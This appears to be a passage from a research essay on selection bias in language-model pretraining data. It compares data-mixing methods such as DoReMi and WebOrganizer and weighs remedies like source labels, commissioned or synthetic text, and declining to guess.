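Even with a fair target, DSIR's simple model of text would limit what the weights can correct. The model treats words and pairs of neighbouring words as independent, so a text's weight is the product of one factor for each word or pair in it. If two words are not neighbours, the weight for having both is the product of their separate factors, and the cross ratio of the weights is one. The weights can therefore correct how common each word is, but they cannot directly correct the association between the two.

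Most other methods set the share of each broad kind of text, known as a domain:

| Method | Objective |
|---|---|
| DoReMi | Make the largest excess loss on any domain as small as possible |
| WebOrganizer | Minimise the loss on correct answers to two benchmarks |
| Olmix | Minimise the average loss on correct answers to 52 tasks, with a limit on repetition |

In *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) trained a small reference model, then a second small model. As the second model trained, they shifted weight towards the domains where its loss most exceeded the reference model's, a gap they call excess loss. They then used the average weights to train a model with 8 billion parameters. On The Pile, this raised the share of general web pages from 11% to 61% and cut scientific papers from arXiv from 11% to 0.4%. Average accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks rose by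 6.5 percentage points.

For WebOrganizer, Wettig and colleagues trained 512 small models on different mixes of its topics and formats. They used the results to predict which mix would do best on MMLU and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Choosing both topics and formats in this way raised a larger model's average accuracy on nine benchmarks from 51.6% to 54.6%.

Wettig and colleagues combined the topic and format mixes by multiplying each topic's share by each format's share, which makes topic and format independent wherever there is enough text. This could erase a real association. Suppose software makes up a tenth of all pages, and documentation makes up 40% of software pages but only 1% of other pages. Documentation is then about 5% of all pages, and multiplying the shares would make it about 5% of the pages on every topic, including software.

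More recent methods have similar objectives. Olmo 3's developers used Olmix, which trains small models on different mixes and uses their results to predict the best mix. *LinMix* (2026) says the goal of mixing is the best possible performance on later tasks. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training about 60 small models per experiment to tune a mix on benchmarks. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) defines the best mix as the one with the lowest loss on a held-out set.

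Multilingual models often use a simpler rule, which raises each language's share to the power 1/T and rescales the shares to add up to one. The survey reports that mT5 and XLM-R used a T of 3.33. If a corpus were 99% one language and 1% another, this value would raise the smaller share to 20%. The rule corrects the under-representation of languages, but not distorted associations within a language. *XDoGE* (2025), which learns a weight for each language, has the same limitation.

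### Benchmark scores and corrected selection

None of these objectives depends on the population that a corpus is supposed to represent. A mix can therefore improve the scores while leaving a distorted association unchanged or making it worse.

For example, the held-out biographies under-represent women born in 1801, so a developer who chose a data mix by its loss on those biographies would favour one that under-represents these women too.

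The chosen weights also depend on the target benchmark and the size of the small model, which have nothing to do with selection. Wettig and colleagues found that the weights chosen for MMLU favoured pages about science and technology, while those chosen for HellaSwag favoured tutorials and pages about hobbies and fashion. DoReMi gave the most extra weight to general web pages when the small model had 280 million parameters, but to pages linked from Reddit when it had a billion. The pass rates that produced the corpus were the same in each case, so these weights cannot be estimates of those rates.

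No published work from 2025 or 2026 seems to weight pretraining text by estimated pass rates. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), another survey, covers methods that set weights by rules of thumb, optimisation, or predictions of a model's performance. *DataFlex* (2026) describes weighting single examples by their influence on training, their loss, or their similarity to a validation set. Frauen and colleagues warn about selection bias in pretraining data, but the research they propose also concerns predicting performance from the data mix. The nearest use of inverse probability weighting is in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, which uses it to correct a test of models' reasoning, not their training text.

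This gap is surprising for filters, since developers can calculate those pass rates. One reason may be that developers have no obvious incentive to make the correction. It would give more weight to the kinds of page they chose to remove, and the usual benchmarks would not measure whether an association had become more accurate.

### Labels, new text and declining to guess

Other remedies do not depend on weights. They differ in which stages of selection they can reach:

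| Remedy | Stages it can reach | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling text with its source | Crawling and filtering, if pass rates differ mainly between sources | Extra tokens, and outside data on the sources |
| Commissioning missing text | Every stage, for things people can still describe | Writers' time |
| Adding synthetic text | Every stage, if the right association is already known | Computing, and the risk of new associations |
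| Declining to guess | None, because it changes only the answer | Extra checks, and some lost information |

Of the remedies that change pretraining itself, labelling takes the fewest resources. A developer could put the website's name or description at the start of each page. Wettig and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Gao and colleagues that models perform better when they train with such information. A ten-token label would add roughly 2% to a page of 430 tokens, which is about the average length in C4.

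Source labels let a model learn a separate association for each source instead of one average across all of them. In the earlier example of a crawler that collects more pages from rich sites, a model with labels could learn how often polished pages are accurate on rich sites and on poor ones. Combining the two rates correctly would still require outside data on how many polished pages each kind of site publishes. Labels also cannot correct for selection within a source, such as a newspaper's preference for stories about plane crashes.

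Commissioned text can supply what people normally leave out, as the experiment with new instructions for photo captions showed, but it is slow to produce. At 1,000 words an hour, about 375 people would have to work full-time for a year to write a billion tokens, only 0.4% of the 240 billion in the largest run by Li and colleagues. Commissioning is therefore more practical for filling a narrow gap, such as the lack of captions that say what is absent, than for correcting web text in general. It also cannot recover what nobody alive remembers, such as the daily lives of farm labourers in 1850.

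Synthetic text is much cheaper, and the experiments with documents about AI behaviour showed that a model's associations with a subject can change when such text makes up about 1% of its training data. The developer has to specify the right association, though, because a model that writes the text freely will reproduce the associations it learned from selected text.

Correcting one association this way can create another. Suppose a corpus has 800 sentences that continue "In 1850," with "he" and 200 that continue with "she", and 20 of the 200 are about nurses. Adding 600 synthetic sentences with "she" balances the pronouns. But if half of the new sentences are about nurses, the share of "she" sentences that are about nurses rises from 10% to 40%. Serrano and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Joshi and He, which similarly found that editing training examples to break one spurious association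 could strengthen others.

Declining to guess leaves the association in the model but keeps it out of some answers. This remedy works the same way whether the association came from writers, publishers or filters, and it needs no access to the training text. The system only has to recognise when a task leaves out a fact it needs, then write "they" or ask the user.

That recognition is still unreliable. With GPT-4, McMilin's detector missed about three quarters of the unspecified sentences in the full test, so the model would have guessed anyway. Declining to guess also doesn't help someone who wants a film script with named characters, or who asks how often landings go wrong. The system could choose each character's gender at random, using shares from a census or survey, but it would need accident statistics to answer the question about landings.
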